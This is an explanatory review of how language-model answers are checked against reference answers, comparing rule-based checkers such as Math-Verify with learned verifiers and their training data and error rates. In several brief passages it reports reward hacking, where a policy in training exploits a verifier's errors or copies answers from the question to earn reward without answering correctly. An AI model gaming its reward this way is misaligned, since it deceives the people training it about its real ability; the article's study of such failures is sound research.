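# Learned verifiers that recover correct answers rejected by rule-based checkers

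## What it means to check an answer against a reference

Answer verification means deciding whether a language model's final answer to a question agrees with a stored reference answer, which the check treats as correct. For example, a geometry exercise might ask for the angle between a side of a square and its diagonal. If the reference answer is π/4 and the model writes 45°, the model is right, because π/4 radians equals 45 degrees.

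A program that compares answers character by character will reject "45°" when the reference is "π/4", although the two angles are equal. Evaluating both as numbers may not help, because a program that drops the degree sign as formatting will compare 45 with 0.785 and reject the answer again. A programmer could add a rule that converts degrees to radians, but then 45° would also pass in an exercise that told the student to answer in radians, where many graders would mark it wrong. The two strings are the same in both exercises, so the checker also needs the question to tell them apart.

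*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) lists a pair nearly identical to this one, 0.5π and 90°, among the equivalences that hand-written rules miss, along with "3 hours" and "180 minutes". *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu et al., 2025) gives a physics example, which asks for the work needed to push a 1 kg box one metre across a rough surface. The reference is 4.9 J, and the rules rejected the model's answer of 4.9 N·m, although a joule is a newton-metre.

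Context can also make a mathematically equal answer wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CompassVerifier* that when a question asks for a simplified expression, an unsimplified formula should fail even if it equals the reference. Otherwise a model could pass by copying out the question. In other cases, whether two answers match depends on the problem. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) give the example in *AutoVerifier* of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which are different numbers in an exact computation but acceptable substitutes in an applied problem where the grader expects a rounded π. "Equivalent" in this field therefore means roughly that a reasonable grader who has seen the question would give credit, which is sometimes looser and sometimes stricter than mathematical equality.

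### The task and its neighbours

*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines answer checking as a function that takes a question, a model's response and a reference answer, and returns 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. It splits the work into extraction and comparison. Extraction finds the final answer in the response, which may also contain long reasoning, intermediate results and abandoned attempts. Comparison decides whether that answer is equivalent to the reference.

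In their formula, the question is used only during extraction, to help pick the final answer from several candidates. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, include the question in the comparison itself. Their function returns 1 when the response and reference are equivalent given the question, though they call the question an optional input. This matters in the angle exercise, where a comparison made without the question must give 45° the same verdict whether or not the exercise asked for radians.

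A rule-based checker computes this function with hand-written rules. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes it as a program that extracts a piece of text, normalises it (rewrites it in a standard form, for instance by removing spaces) and compares the result with the reference. A learned verifier is a language model trained to give the verdict instead, and it can read the question and both answers.

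Some responses and questions don't fit a verdict of 1 or 0. Liu and colleagues add a third label, "Invalid", for responses that break off, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer, and for questions that are themselves defective. They also exclude proofs, open-ended problems and numerical answers without a clear tolerance from their test set, which leaves questions with short, definite answers. Even for these, a perfect verifier will reject a correct response if the reference answer is wrong. Xu and colleagues found three questions with wrong reference answers while validating their data.

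The function's output also doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, so a correct answer from bad reasoning scores 1. Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that whether this counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted to reward. Checking the individual steps is a separate task called process verification. Liu and colleagues report that evaluators use it less because it is unstable and expensive, and that in reinforcement learning it had not shown a substantial advantage over checking final answers.

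Judging a solution without a reference is a different problem, because the judge in effect has to know or work out the answer. The prompt for this task in *VerifyBench* (2025) contains a maths problem and a proposed solution, and the judge must say whether the solution is correct. According to *SAGE* (2025), the weakness of such a judge is that it can draw only on the knowledge stored in its weights.

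In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference helps. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. (Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) They then scored several graders on agreement with the ground truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without a reference and 0.98 with one. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference.

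On this test, having the reference helped more than being nearly 400 times larger. But the ground truth came from Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, so the result shows that a small model can reproduce the rules where they work well. It doesn't show how the model does on pairs like π/4 and 45°. Better evidence comes from two other benchmarks, where Chandak and colleagues graded responses by hand and found that recent models with a reference agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

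Some answers are easier to check without a reference. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, many graphs are correct and the reference is only one of them. Checking the model's graph for a cycle is easier than comparing the graph with the reference.

### Where the verdict goes

One use of checking is to score models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with reference answers. A model's accuracy is the share of its answers that the checker accepts, so the published figure depends partly on the checker. Xin audited four checker configurations, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of harmless rewrites of the reference answers.

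Benchmark designers can avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions, which a simple program can grade, but a model may then pick the right option without being able to produce the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options without the questions, and it still chose correctly 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark with ten options per question.

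The other use is in training, through a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. At each step, the language model being trained, called the policy, receives a batch of questions and writes several answers, called rollouts, to each. A checker compares each rollout with the reference answer and assigns a numerical reward, in the simplest case 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-reward rollouts more likely and low-reward rollouts less likely. Nobody has to write out model solutions or grade answers by hand.

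*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) popularized training language models by checking their final answers against references. At each of 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The reward depended on whether the final result was correct and whether the response followed a prescribed format, but it did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

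At that volume the checker has to be cheap. Ma and colleagues say that a leading model such as Gemini 2.0 could judge equivalence well but would cost too much in large-scale training, which is why learned verifiers tend to be small. DeepSeek-AI used rules to reward reasoning tasks partly because of cost, but also because it had seen policies raise their reward by exploiting a neural network's errors instead of answering better. A learned verifier makes this problem, known as reward hacking, possible again.

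An error also does more harm in training than in scoring. On a benchmark, a wrong verdict changes the score. In training, according to Xin, a wrong rejection penalises the policy for something it should be doing, and a wrong acceptance rewards it for a wrong answer.

### Counting the errors

A false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers, 600 of them correct, and the checker accepts 540 of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. Later in training, the policy gives another 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct, and the checker hasn't changed.

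| | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 900 |
| Correct and accepted | 540 | 810 |
| Correct but rejected (false negatives) | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong but accepted (false positives) | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and rejected | 400 | 100 |
| All rejections | 460 | 190 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% |
| False omission rate | 13% | 47% |

Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, which is 540 of 600 for the earlier policy and 810 of 900 for the later one. The false-negative rate is one minus recall, or 10% for both policies. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The false omission rate is the share of rejected answers that are correct, which is 60 of 460 for the earlier policy and 90 of 190 for the later one.

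That last figure more than triples even though the checker treats each kind of answer as before. As the policy improves, it produces more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, so correct answers make up a growing share of the rejections. If p is the share of correct answers, r is the recall, and there are no false positives, the false omission rate is p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p). At 90% recall, most rejected answers are correct once more than about 91% of all answers are correct.

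The same effect occurs in medical screening. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that the more common a disease is, the less a negative result rules it out, even when the sensitivity of the test (its recall) stays the same. Here, a correct answer corresponds to the disease. DeepSeek-AI reported that accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With a recall of 90%, that rise would increase the false omission rate from about 2% to 26%. The real rate was probably lower, because AIME answers are plain numbers, which rules handle well.

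Holding recall fixed is a simplification that makes rule-based checkers look better than they are. Huang and colleagues found that the recall of these checkers falls when stronger models write the answers, which raises the false omission rate further.

The false omission rate is easily confused with the false-negative rate. Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of the answers one checker had rejected were correct. That is a false omission rate, though their abstract describes it as a share of all responses. Huang and colleagues report an average recall of 86% for rule-based checkers, which means a false-negative rate of 14%. The two figures come from different data and checkers, but a single checker could produce both. With 86% recall and no false positives, its false omission rate would be 38.5% if about 82% of the answers were correct.

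False positives follow the opposite pattern. If the checker also accepts one in twenty wrong answers, it accepts 20 of the earlier policy's 400, and precision drops to 540 out of 560, or 96.4%. It accepts only 5 of the later policy's 100, and precision rises back to 99.4%. A better policy therefore makes a lenient checker look better, as long as the mixture of wrong answers stays the same. Reward hacking changes that mixture, because the policy learns to produce the wrong answers that the checker accepts.

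### Four learned verifiers

Four learned verifiers from 2025 appear throughout the research on this problem. xVerify (Chen et al., April) is a family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, built to score benchmark answers. TinyV (Xu et al., May) has 1.5 billion parameters and rechecks only the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. The general-verifier (Ma et al., May) also has 1.5 billion parameters, but it replaces the rules in training and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. CompassVerifier (Liu et al., August) is meant for both scoring and training and covers mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning questions.

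## How rule-based checkers reject correct answers, and how many

Researchers who train models on mathematics usually use one of a few open-source checkers, three of which Huang and colleagues describe. The verl checker, part of the verl training framework, mostly compares strings. The Qwen-Math checker, which the Qwen team wrote to evaluate its own models, and Math-Verify, which Hugging Face released later, can also convert mathematical notation into expressions that software can calculate with. Xu and colleagues studied Prime Verifier, which also recognises some expressions as equal when their strings differ.

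All four checkers extract an answer from the response, normalise it and compare it with the reference. An error at any of these steps can make them reject a correct answer.

### Extraction

Until February 2025, the mathematics test on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, required each response to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct". The checker looked for the answer only in that slot. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists correct responses from which this checker extracted nothing. One gave the fraction 1/9 after the words "So it's", and another gave 5 inside `\boxed{}`, a command in LaTeX, the typesetting language models usually use for mathematics.

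Hugging Face replaced the checker with Math-Verify and rescored all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. On average, a model got credit for 61 more of the 1,324 problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. DeepSeek models almost tripled their scores, because they usually box their answers. The average gain reflects repairs to normalisation and comparison as well as extraction.

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* searches more widely. According to its documentation, it tries a list of search patterns in order, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the program starts with the last one. It returns the first match that it can convert into a mathematical expression. The LaTeX search only finds expressions in a box or between delimiters such as dollar signs, so it finds `\[x = 1\]` but misses x = 1 on its own.

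A wide search can also pick up values that the model never gave as its final answer. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran Math-Verify on 100 constructed responses. Math-Verify rejected none of the 40 correct ones, but it accepted all ten responses that contained the right value somewhere but had no marked final answer. A stricter checker rejected those ten, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, while Math-Verify could parse 90.

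Many training setups tell the model to box its answer and check only the box, which avoids searching the rest of the response but rejects correct answers written outside the box. Xu and colleagues did this, and ModelScope's `trinity.utils.math_eval_utils` module, a simplified version of the Qwen-Math checker, supports only the boxed format.

### Normalisation

The simplest checkers normalise answers with a list of text replacements. The evaluation script *HRA / llama /inference /util.py* has a rule that turns a/b into `\frac{a}{b}`, the LaTeX command for a fraction. Another rule turns 0.5 into `\frac{1}{2}` but applies only to that string. To match 0.25 with 1/4, the program has to rely on a later numerical comparison.

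Math-Verify and the Qwen-Math checker then convert the text into an expression for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Before converting, Math-Verify removes units ("10 cm" becomes 10), turns 10% into 0.1, and repairs malformed fractions. For training, however, Hugging Face recommends switching off some of these repairs so that the policy has to write valid LaTeX. A correct answer with a malformed fraction may then earn no reward, by design.

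A checker can fail to convert an answer or lose part of it in the conversion. The leaderboard's old checker could not convert "100%", intervals or matrices, and it reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to the number 0. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar fault in the Qwen checker, which dropped the exponent when it parsed a boxed a².

He et al. compared five checkers to choose one for training Skywork-OR1, a family of open reasoning models. They discarded the Qwen checker because it lost information and Prime Verifier because it sometimes stalled. They then ran the other three on answers from a 7-billion-parameter model and checked some of the verdicts by hand. The verl checker and one from the DeepScaleR project rejected more correct answers and accepted more wrong ones than Math-Verify, though He et al. give no error rates. Math-Verify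 still failed on some unusual formats and on questions with several answers.

The reference answer must also be parsed, and a checker that misreads it will reject a correct response. He and colleagues found that parsing the reference directly could change the expression. They solved this by first putting the reference inside `\boxed{}`, a step they call crucial. This fits Math-Verify's requirement that LaTeX be in a box or between delimiters, which datasets often leave out. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* also boxes references before passing them to Math-Verify.

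### Comparison

Math-Verify first compares the normalised strings, then the structure of the two expressions, so that a + b matches b + a. It checks whether numbers agree to a set precision. For other expressions, it subtracts one from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero.

Checking whether the difference between two expressions is zero works only if the parser reads both correctly. Huang and colleagues give an example about counting the crossings of the diagonals of a polygon with n corners, when no three diagonals meet at one point. Every choice of four corners gives one crossing, so the reference answer is C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four things from n. The model wrote the equivalent expression n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, but the rule-based checker rejected it. A parser that reads C_n^4 as a variable with a subscript and an exponent cannot find that the difference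 is zero.

Some rejections are deliberate. By default, Math-Verify rejects the answer 1 < x < 2 when the reference is the interval (1, 2), but accepts the interval when the reference is the inequality. Hugging Face explains that a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise collect the reward by copying it from the question. This default also rejects correct answers from models that solve the problem and write the solution as an inequality. Users can switch it off.

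### Seven kinds of rejected answers

Xu and colleagues sorted the correct answers that Prime Verifier had rejected into seven classes with 31 subtypes. The table gives one of their example pairs for each class.

| Class | Subtypes | Reference answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting and syntax | 6 | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Mathematical notation | 5 | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 4 | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
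| Numerical form | 4 | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Language and context | 4 | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Sets and lists | 4 | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
| Choice of symbols | 4 | … + πk | … + nπ |

A language model, Grok-3-mini, then labeled every problem on which at least one correct answer had been rejected. Language differences were the most common class, followed by formatting and notation. Rules also help least with language differences. A programmer can write a rule that ignores the order of a list, but no short rule can establish that "odd" answers a question about the number of participants in a tournament.

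Several of the examples are open to dispute. The fraction 600/7 is 85.714285…, so 85.71 is an approximation, and a teacher who asked for an exact value would mark it wrong. In another pair, the reference is 1.27% and the answer is 1.3%, which is wrong if the question asked for two decimal places. An exact answer is much easier to accept when the reference is rounded, as in another pair from Xu and colleagues, where the reference is 6.46 days and the model wrote 84/13.

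The pair (−∞, −5) and k < −5 counts as a checker error here, although Math-Verify is designed to reject this kind of answer. Another pair seems to be a mistake, because the reference lists two sequences, 10 to 14 and −2 to 2, but the model's answer, as printed, leaves out the 10. Any count of false negatives therefore depends on the grader's conventions for rounding, notation and completeness.

### Counting the wrong rejections

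Xu and colleagues started from Big-Math, a collection of just over 250,000 mathematics problems with reference answers. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write four responses to each problem and checked the responses with Prime Verifier. They kept the 226,000 rejected responses that contained a boxed answer.

Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then checked each rejected answer against the question and the reference answer. An answer counted as correct only if both models accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were correct. These were answers to 40,000 different problems. In one source, a set of Chinese school exercises, more than half of the rejections were wrong.

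The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with one, a response that lacked part of the solution. Few of the 87,000 are therefore likely to be mistakes, at least by the reviewers' own convention. They report no such check on the other 139,000 rejections, which may include correct answers that one of the two models failed to recognise. The prompt may also have led the models to accept wrong answers, because it told both that they were looking for false negatives, and the answer was correct in all four of its worked examples.

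This figure is the false omission rate, but the abstract describes it as a share of all responses. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, so the true share is closer to 9%. The confusion has probably spread, since Xin mentions false-negative rates near 38% and cites a different paper for them.

Xu and colleagues don't report the false-negative rate, but their numbers allow an estimate. If all million responses contained a boxed answer, Prime Verifier accepted about 774,000. Adding the 87,000 correct answers it rejected gives a total of 861,000 correct answers and a false-negative rate of 10.1%. The 226,000 rejections exclude responses without a box, so the number of accepted answers must be somewhat lower. If 100,000 responses had no box, the rate rises to 11.4%.

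This estimate excludes correct answers that were never boxed. It also assumes that the checker accepted no wrong answers and that the two language models identified exactly the correct answers among the rejected ones. Any correct answers they missed would raise the rate, and judging cases like 85.71 more strictly would lower it. A reasonable estimate is roughly 10% or a little more. The false omission rate is much higher because it rises with the model's accuracy, and under the same assumptions about 86% of this model's answers were correct.

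### Recall by checker and subject

Huang and colleagues measured recall directly by labelling both accepted and rejected answers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, collected 8,000 responses from several models and had GPT-4o judge whether each matched the reference answer. Two people also labelled 1,000 examples, some from a fifth dataset, WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. Their labels agreed with GPT-4o's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

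The table shows recall on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of the models. The average covers the four mathematics datasets.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

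Huang and colleagues quote an average recall of 86% for rule-based checkers, which matches the recall of the verl checker, a tool that does little more than compare strings. Math-Verify averages about 93%, so it rejects about 7% of correct answers instead of 14%. The estimate for Prime Verifier is about 90%, but it comes from different problems and a smaller model.

Among the mathematics datasets, all three checkers do worst on Skywork-OR1. He et al. kept a problem in that dataset only if Math-Verify could extract an answer from the worked solution and match it to the stored one. This selection favoured Math-Verify, but Math-Verify still rejected 12% of the correct answers.

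Rule-based checkers reject far more correct answers outside mathematics. On WebInstruct-Verified, Math-Verify rejected more than half of the correct answers and the verl checker rejected about two thirds. The Qwen-Math checker did 11 points better than Math-Verify there, although the two perform almost equally in mathematics. A ranking of checkers from one subject may therefore not hold in another.

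Recall also depends on which model wrote the answers. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on responses from two DeepSeek models that write long chains of reasoning, and it was higher on responses from weaker Qwen models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems, which only the stronger models solve and whose answers the rules often misjudge. If that is right, the checker fails most often on the problems that a model has only just become able to solve.

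Nearly every answer that the three checkers accepted was correct, with precision of at least 0.99 in mathematics and 0.98 on WebInstruct-Verified. Other rule-based code can be less reliable. In *HRA / llama /inference /util.py*, if an error interrupts the comparison, the program instead compares the first answer with itself, which should always succeed.

### Errors certified by construction

Both counts so far depend on how a language model graded the answers, including cases like 85.71. Xin's audit, published in September 2026, avoided this by building test answers whose correctness is known in advance. Some are reference answers rewritten in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a period at the end or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`, which prints the same fraction larger. If a checker rejects one of these, that is a false negative. Other rewrites change the meaning, for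 instance by adding 1 to a number, and accepting one of those is a false positive.

Xin applied 43 such transformations to 4,990 reference answers, which produced 307,420 verdicts. About 3,000 of the references came from existing datasets. Xin wrote the other 2,000 because answers such as sets and intervals are rare there. Xin counted a rejection as an error only if the checker is described as handling that kind of answer.

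It covered Math-Verify in two configurations, one that searches for LaTeX and one that searches only for plain expressions. It also covered a string normaliser derived from DeepSeek-Math and a three-stage checker that tries string comparison, then numerical comparison, then SymPy.

| Checker | Harmless rewrites accepted | Accepted, dataset answers only | Failures due to whitespace and punctuation |
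|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87.8% | 50.3% |
| Three-stage checker | 87.3% | 88.3% | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 84.1% | 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% | 74.1% |

The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the harmless rewrites, so naming the library isn't enough to identify the checker. The rules that run can also depend on what software is installed. For example, PyTorch includes reward code for MATH that uses Math-Verify only if it is installed.

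When the made-up references are left out, the string normaliser drops from 95.2% to 87.8% and falls just behind the three-stage checker, although Xin says the ordering is preserved. The three-stage checker failed on harmless rewrites only when the parser crashed and returned no verdict. The string normaliser always returned a verdict, but it rejected about a quarter of the harmless rewrites involving fractions and decimals and 35% of those involving square roots.

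Xin concludes that most of the problem is whitespace and punctuation, which would be much easier to fix than LaTeX parsing, the cause given in earlier explanations. Both Math-Verify configurations accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction with a period after it. In the LaTeX configuration, Math-Verify rejected 37% of rewrites of this kind.

The 93% in the table partly reflects the design of the test, however, since half of the rewrites given to this configuration changed only whitespace or punctuation. It rejected only about 3% of the other half, although it rejected 37.5% of the sets. Missing delimiters may also have contributed to the failures. According to Math-Verify's documentation, normalisation cleans up spaces and dots, so the rejected periods are surprising. But the pairs that Xin prints are bare LaTeX, without delimiters, and the documentation notes that the LaTeX search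 finds nothing in such text. If the audit supplied the answers in that form, a training pipeline that boxes both answers might see fewer of these failures.

The audit also found a false positive that an average would hide. The three-stage checker treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. It therefore accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000, and rejected every one when the reference was smaller. The other three configurations rejected all off-by-one answers.

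Testing checkers on rewritten reference answers avoids disputes over what counts as correct, but it doesn't measure how often they reject correct answers from models. The measured rates can't generally be a lower bound on the false-negative rate for model outputs, although Xin describes them that way. The LaTeX configuration of Math-Verify rejected 20% of the harmless rewrites, while Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejected about 7% of correct answers in mathematics. Models probably don't end half of their answers with a stray period or newline. Estimating recall from Xin's figures would require counting how often models write each of the 43 variants.

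## How the learned verifiers are trained

Developers build a learned verifier by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on examples of a single task. Each example contains a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a label, which is the verdict the verifier should learn to give. For the verifier xVerify, Chen and colleagues define equivalence formally: mathematical expressions must match after normalisation, text must match in meaning, and symbols must match after standardisation. xVerify has to learn these comparisons from its examples because they are not programmed into it.

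A verifier's training data therefore largely determines what it accepts, and the four verifiers differ most in how their developers collected and labelled that data. They also differ in whether they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SCI-Verifier* that a verifier should, and they trained a fifth verifier to demonstrate this on questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science.

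| Verifier | Source of labels | Training examples | Reads | Writes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyV | Two language models that had to agree | 159,000 | Extracted answer | True or false | 1.5 billion |
| xVerify | GPT-4o twice, people for harder cases | 43,204 | Whole response | Correct or incorrect | 0.5 to 32 billion |
| CompassVerifier | Mostly DeepSeek-V3, under several prompts | 96,832 | Whole response | Correct, incorrect or invalid | 3, 7 or 32 billion |
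| general-verifier | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Drawn from 230,000 questions | Extracted answer | Reasoning, then true or false | 1.5 billion |
| SCI-Verifier | Five language models, people for some | 14,000 | Whole response | Reasoning, then true or false | 4 or 8 billion |

All five also read the question and the reference answer.

### Who supplies the labels

Labeling answers by hand is slow. Chen and colleagues hired eight annotators, who spent 15 working days on their share of 47,501 responses. All five teams therefore took most of their labels from stronger language models, known as teachers, and most teams looked for ways to catch the teachers' mistakes.

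To label training data for TinyV, Xu and colleagues reused the verdicts they had collected when counting the correct answers that Prime Verifier rejected. They labeled a rejected answer "True" if both Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini had accepted it. They labeled the other rejected answers "False", presumably including those on which the two models disagreed.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o label every response twice, with written reasoning both times but under different instructions. In the training set, people then reviewed the harder maths problems and any response with two different verdicts. The other training labels were kept without human review. In the test sets, people reviewed every response.

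Liu and colleagues used voting to choose their examples as well as to label them. They collected 1.3 million responses from 53 models and used three Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to get quick verdicts on each response. For some maths datasets, they also included a verdict from Math-Verify. They discarded responses on which all the verdicts agreed as too easy to be useful.

DeepSeek-V3 then judged the remaining responses several times, with written reasoning and under different prompts. The core of the training set consists of 54,420 responses on which its verdicts agreed, about 4% of the original collection. After more filtering, people labelled about 5,000 of the responses still in dispute, mainly for the test set.

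Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote both the answers and the labels used to train general-verifier. For SCI-Verifier, five language models judged each answer. Zheng and colleagues dropped the examples on which the models disagreed substantially, and people labelled some of the rest.

### Errors that pass from teacher to student

Comparing two verdicts catches a mistake only if it appears in just one of them. A second prompt will catch some of GPT-4o's occasional mistakes, but probably not those where it consistently fails to recognize that two answers are equivalent. The same applies to repeated verdicts from DeepSeek-V3. TinyV's two teachers come from different companies, so they should share fewer errors, although both used the same prompt.

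Liu and colleagues suspect that the language models' mistaken verdicts accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. When people labelled the disputed responses, they found that most were wrong, though at least one verdict had accepted each of them. This isn't conclusive, because difficult questions produce more wrong answers to begin with. But if language models are generally too lenient as judges, a verifier trained on their unreviewed verdicts will also accept some wrong answers.

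TinyV's labels could also err in the other direction, because TinyV learned to reject any correct answer that either teacher had failed to recognise.

Some labels depend on conventions that another teacher might not share. TinyV's teachers accepted 85.71 for 600/7, and Xu and colleagues list numerical approximations among the rewrites that preserve an answer's meaning. Liu and colleagues did not allow rewrites to lose precision, so the two verifiers probably learned different rules for rounding.

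Labeling conventions can differ even within one dataset. Chen and colleagues told their human annotators to require an exact string match for names, places and dates, but told GPT-4o to compare meaning. An annotator who strictly followed the exact-match rule would reject "9 May" when the reference is "May 9", while GPT-4o would probably accept it, so the label would depend on whether a person reviewed the example.

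A student verifier can also fail to reproduce its teacher's judgments. Ma and colleagues took 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted and gave them to the general-verifier, which accepted 78.7%. A rule-based checker built on Math-Verify accepted 22.2%. A verifier that accepted everything would have scored 100%, so the test measures how often the student rejected answers its teacher had accepted, but not how often it accepts wrong answers.

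The 22.2% is also less than half the recall that Huang and colleagues measured for Math-Verify on Ma and colleagues' dataset, WebInstruct-Verified. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels and answers from other models. The gap suggests that Gemini judged answers more leniently than GPT-4o, phrased its own answers in ways the rules handle badly, or both.

A learned verifier can be at least as accurate as the teacher model it was trained on. On Chen and colleagues' human-labelled test set, the 7-billion-parameter xVerify was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 97.0% for its teacher, GPT-4o, with reasoning. The human corrections in xVerify's training data may explain the small advantage.

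### Collecting answers

All the real answers in TinyV's training data come from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and Prime Verifier rejected all of them. This data suits TinyV because it is used to recheck rejected answers, but TinyV may be less accurate on answers from models that phrase them differently.

To get more variety, Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 responses from 19 models on 24 datasets in English, Chinese and other languages, using eight kinds of prompt. Some prompts included worked examples, some asked for step-by-step reasoning, and some required the response to end with "The answer is". The training set draws on 15 of the models and 17 of the datasets, and the team kept the others for testing.

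xVerify's training set contains fewer distinct reference answers than examples. For instance, 1,333 examples come from only 20 AIME questions, and another 1,625 come from 26 questions in the AMC, an easier American competition. Each of these reference answers appears more than 60 times on average, paired with different responses.

Ma and colleagues obtained the data for general-verifier while building WebInstruct-Verified. They started from WebInstruct, a collection of about 5 million questions and instructions from educational websites, and went back to the original pages to find answers written by people. Gemini 1.5 Pro then picked out about 1 million questions with short, checkable answers. After removing maths problems below university level, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash write eight answers to each question. They dropped the questions whose eight answers were all right or all wrong, which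 left about 230,000.

This filtering helps the verifier, because every remaining question has at least one answer that Gemini marked right and one that it marked wrong, to compare with the same reference. But if Gemini marked every correct answer to a question wrong, the filter removed the question, so references that are unusually hard to match are probably rare in the verifier's training set.

### Rewriting answers

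Most teams added artificial examples to the real ones. Xu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for at least five equivalent versions of a reference answer, and language models then labelled the results. The prompt gave examples of reordering a list, replacing LaTeX with plain text, adding variable names and paraphrasing.

The real answers and the rewrites together made 638,000 examples. If all 226,000 rejected answers are included, about 412,000 of the examples are rewrites. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV on a sample of 159,000, half labelled "True" and half "False", so that it couldn't do well by always giving the more common verdict.

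In use, rejected answers will rarely be split equally between correct and incorrect. Of the answers that Prime Verifier had rejected, 38.5% were correct. TinyV's training data had a higher share of correct answers, which may make TinyV accept answers somewhat too often. During reinforcement learning, the share of rejected answers that are correct tends to rise as the policy improves, so no fixed balance would suit a whole run.

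Chen and colleagues rewrote questions and responses as well as references. In multiple-choice questions, they replaced the option letters with numerals and added or removed irrelevant options. In maths problems, GPT-4o wrote three to five equivalent forms of the reference answer, such as "2.7×10^3" or "Two thousand seven hundred" for 2700. It did the same for the final answers in responses.

They also varied the sentence that announces the answer, using 20 phrasings, 18 ways of marking up the answer and five kinds of separator, which allow up to 1,800 combinations. All this increased the training set from 36,941 to 43,204 examples.

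Liu and colleagues used three methods for CompassVerifier, the first of which targets formulas. DeepSeek-V3 generated up to three variants of a reference answer, for example by rearranging it or turning a fraction into a decimal without losing precision. An algebra program then checked that each variant was equivalent, and experts reviewed some of them. This produced 18,118 examples from 14 scientific and engineering disciplines. The check makes the labels more reliable but limits the variants to equivalences that software can confirm.

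The second method starts from the mistakes of language models that act as judges. Experts reviewed 5,000 labelled examples and explained why each verdict was right or wrong. The team grouped these explanations into common kinds of error, turned them into 34 templates, and used the templates to generate 24,294 examples. Under the guidelines behind the templates, a verifier should reject an interval with the wrong endpoints, but accept one of several valid answers unless the question asks for all of them. If a question asks how much a quantity decreased, −5 and 5 can both be correct.

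The third method varies the prompt so the verifier doesn't depend on one wording of its instructions. Liu and colleagues also altered long responses, for instance by cutting out part of the reasoning.

The CompassVerifier paper measured the effect of the first two methods on its 7-billion-parameter model, using its own test set, VerifierBench. The example counts in this table are right only if each run used all the data of its kind.

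| Training data | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Core set | 54,420 | 84.0% |
| Core set and formula variants | 72,538 | 86.7% |
| Core set and error templates | 78,714 | 86.4% |
| All three | 96,832 | 87.5% |

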